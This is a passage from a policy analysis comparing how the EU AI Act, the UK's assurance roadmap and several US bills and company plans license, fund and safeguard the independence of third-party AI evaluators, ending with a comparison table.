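The Act is stricter on independence than the American bill in one respect. A notified body must be independent of the competitors of the company whose system it examines, as well as of the company itself. An AI developer that bought a notified body therefore could not use it to certify its own systems or those of its rivals, so it would have little reason to buy one for its certification business. Notified bodies also may not sell consulting that conflicts with their independence. But one notified body may buy another, subject to ordinary merger law.

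The EU AI Act requires most notified bodies to carry liability insurance, whereas the FRONTIER Act would shield IVOs from most claims. The European rule gives certifiers and their insurers more reason to be careful, but it raises the cost of entry. When a notified body loses its approval, the EU Act allows its certificates to remain valid for nine months, provided that the systems pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and another notified body agrees to take responsibility for them. This requires another notified body with enough staff to take on the work.

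The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The delay gives certifiers more time to prepare, but new firms must wait longer for income. The European Commission's 2025 proposal for the amendment allowed certifiers that also work under product-safety laws to submit a single application for both kinds of approval. That would save money mainly for established product certifiers, while a start-up that tested only AI would gain nothing.

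Notified bodies don't examine general-purpose models such as the ones behind chatbots. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 adds that independent outsiders should normally take part. Under the code, a developer may go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days, finds nobody qualified. An open call would let unknown evaluators apply, but the developer would still judge whether they were qualified.

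Britain has no licence for AI evaluators and no general duty to hire one. The government's 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance starts with professional certification for individual evaluators, not approval of firms. This could help start-ups, since a team of three certified evaluators could show its competence before it had any clients. Certification would reveal less about whether their employer depended on an AI developer for most of its income. In the roadmap, the government also promised the £11 million innovation fund and said it planned guidance on what information evaluators need from their clients. The roadmap leaves buy-outs to ordinary merger law.

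### The five tools compared

The table shows which of these laws and proposals include open licensing, support for new firms, a way of assigning clients to evaluators, limits on market share, and control of buy-outs. It leaves out Virginia, which has so far only ordered a study. "None reported" means that published summaries of the measure mention no such provision.

| Law or proposal | Open licensing | Support for new firms | Assigning clients | Limits on market share | Control of buy-outs |
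|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, with no limit on numbers | Immunity from most lawsuits | No, but officials can order extra assessments | No | Only loss of the licence if independence from the AI industry suffers |
| Connecticut's pilot (law) | Up to five organisations | None reported | No | None reported | None reported |
| California's SB 813 (failed) | Accreditation by the attorney general | None reported | No | None reported | None reported |
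| Anthropic's plan | Yes | Pooled funding | Safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators | None reported | None reported |
| OpenAI's plan | No licence | A common audit method | No | None reported | None reported |
| EU AI Act (law) | Yes, with no limit on numbers | Very little | Only for some public uses, where an authority does the work | No | Indirect, through independence from developers and their competitors |
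| UK roadmap (policy) | No licence; certification of individuals planned | £11 million fund | No | No | Ordinary merger law only |
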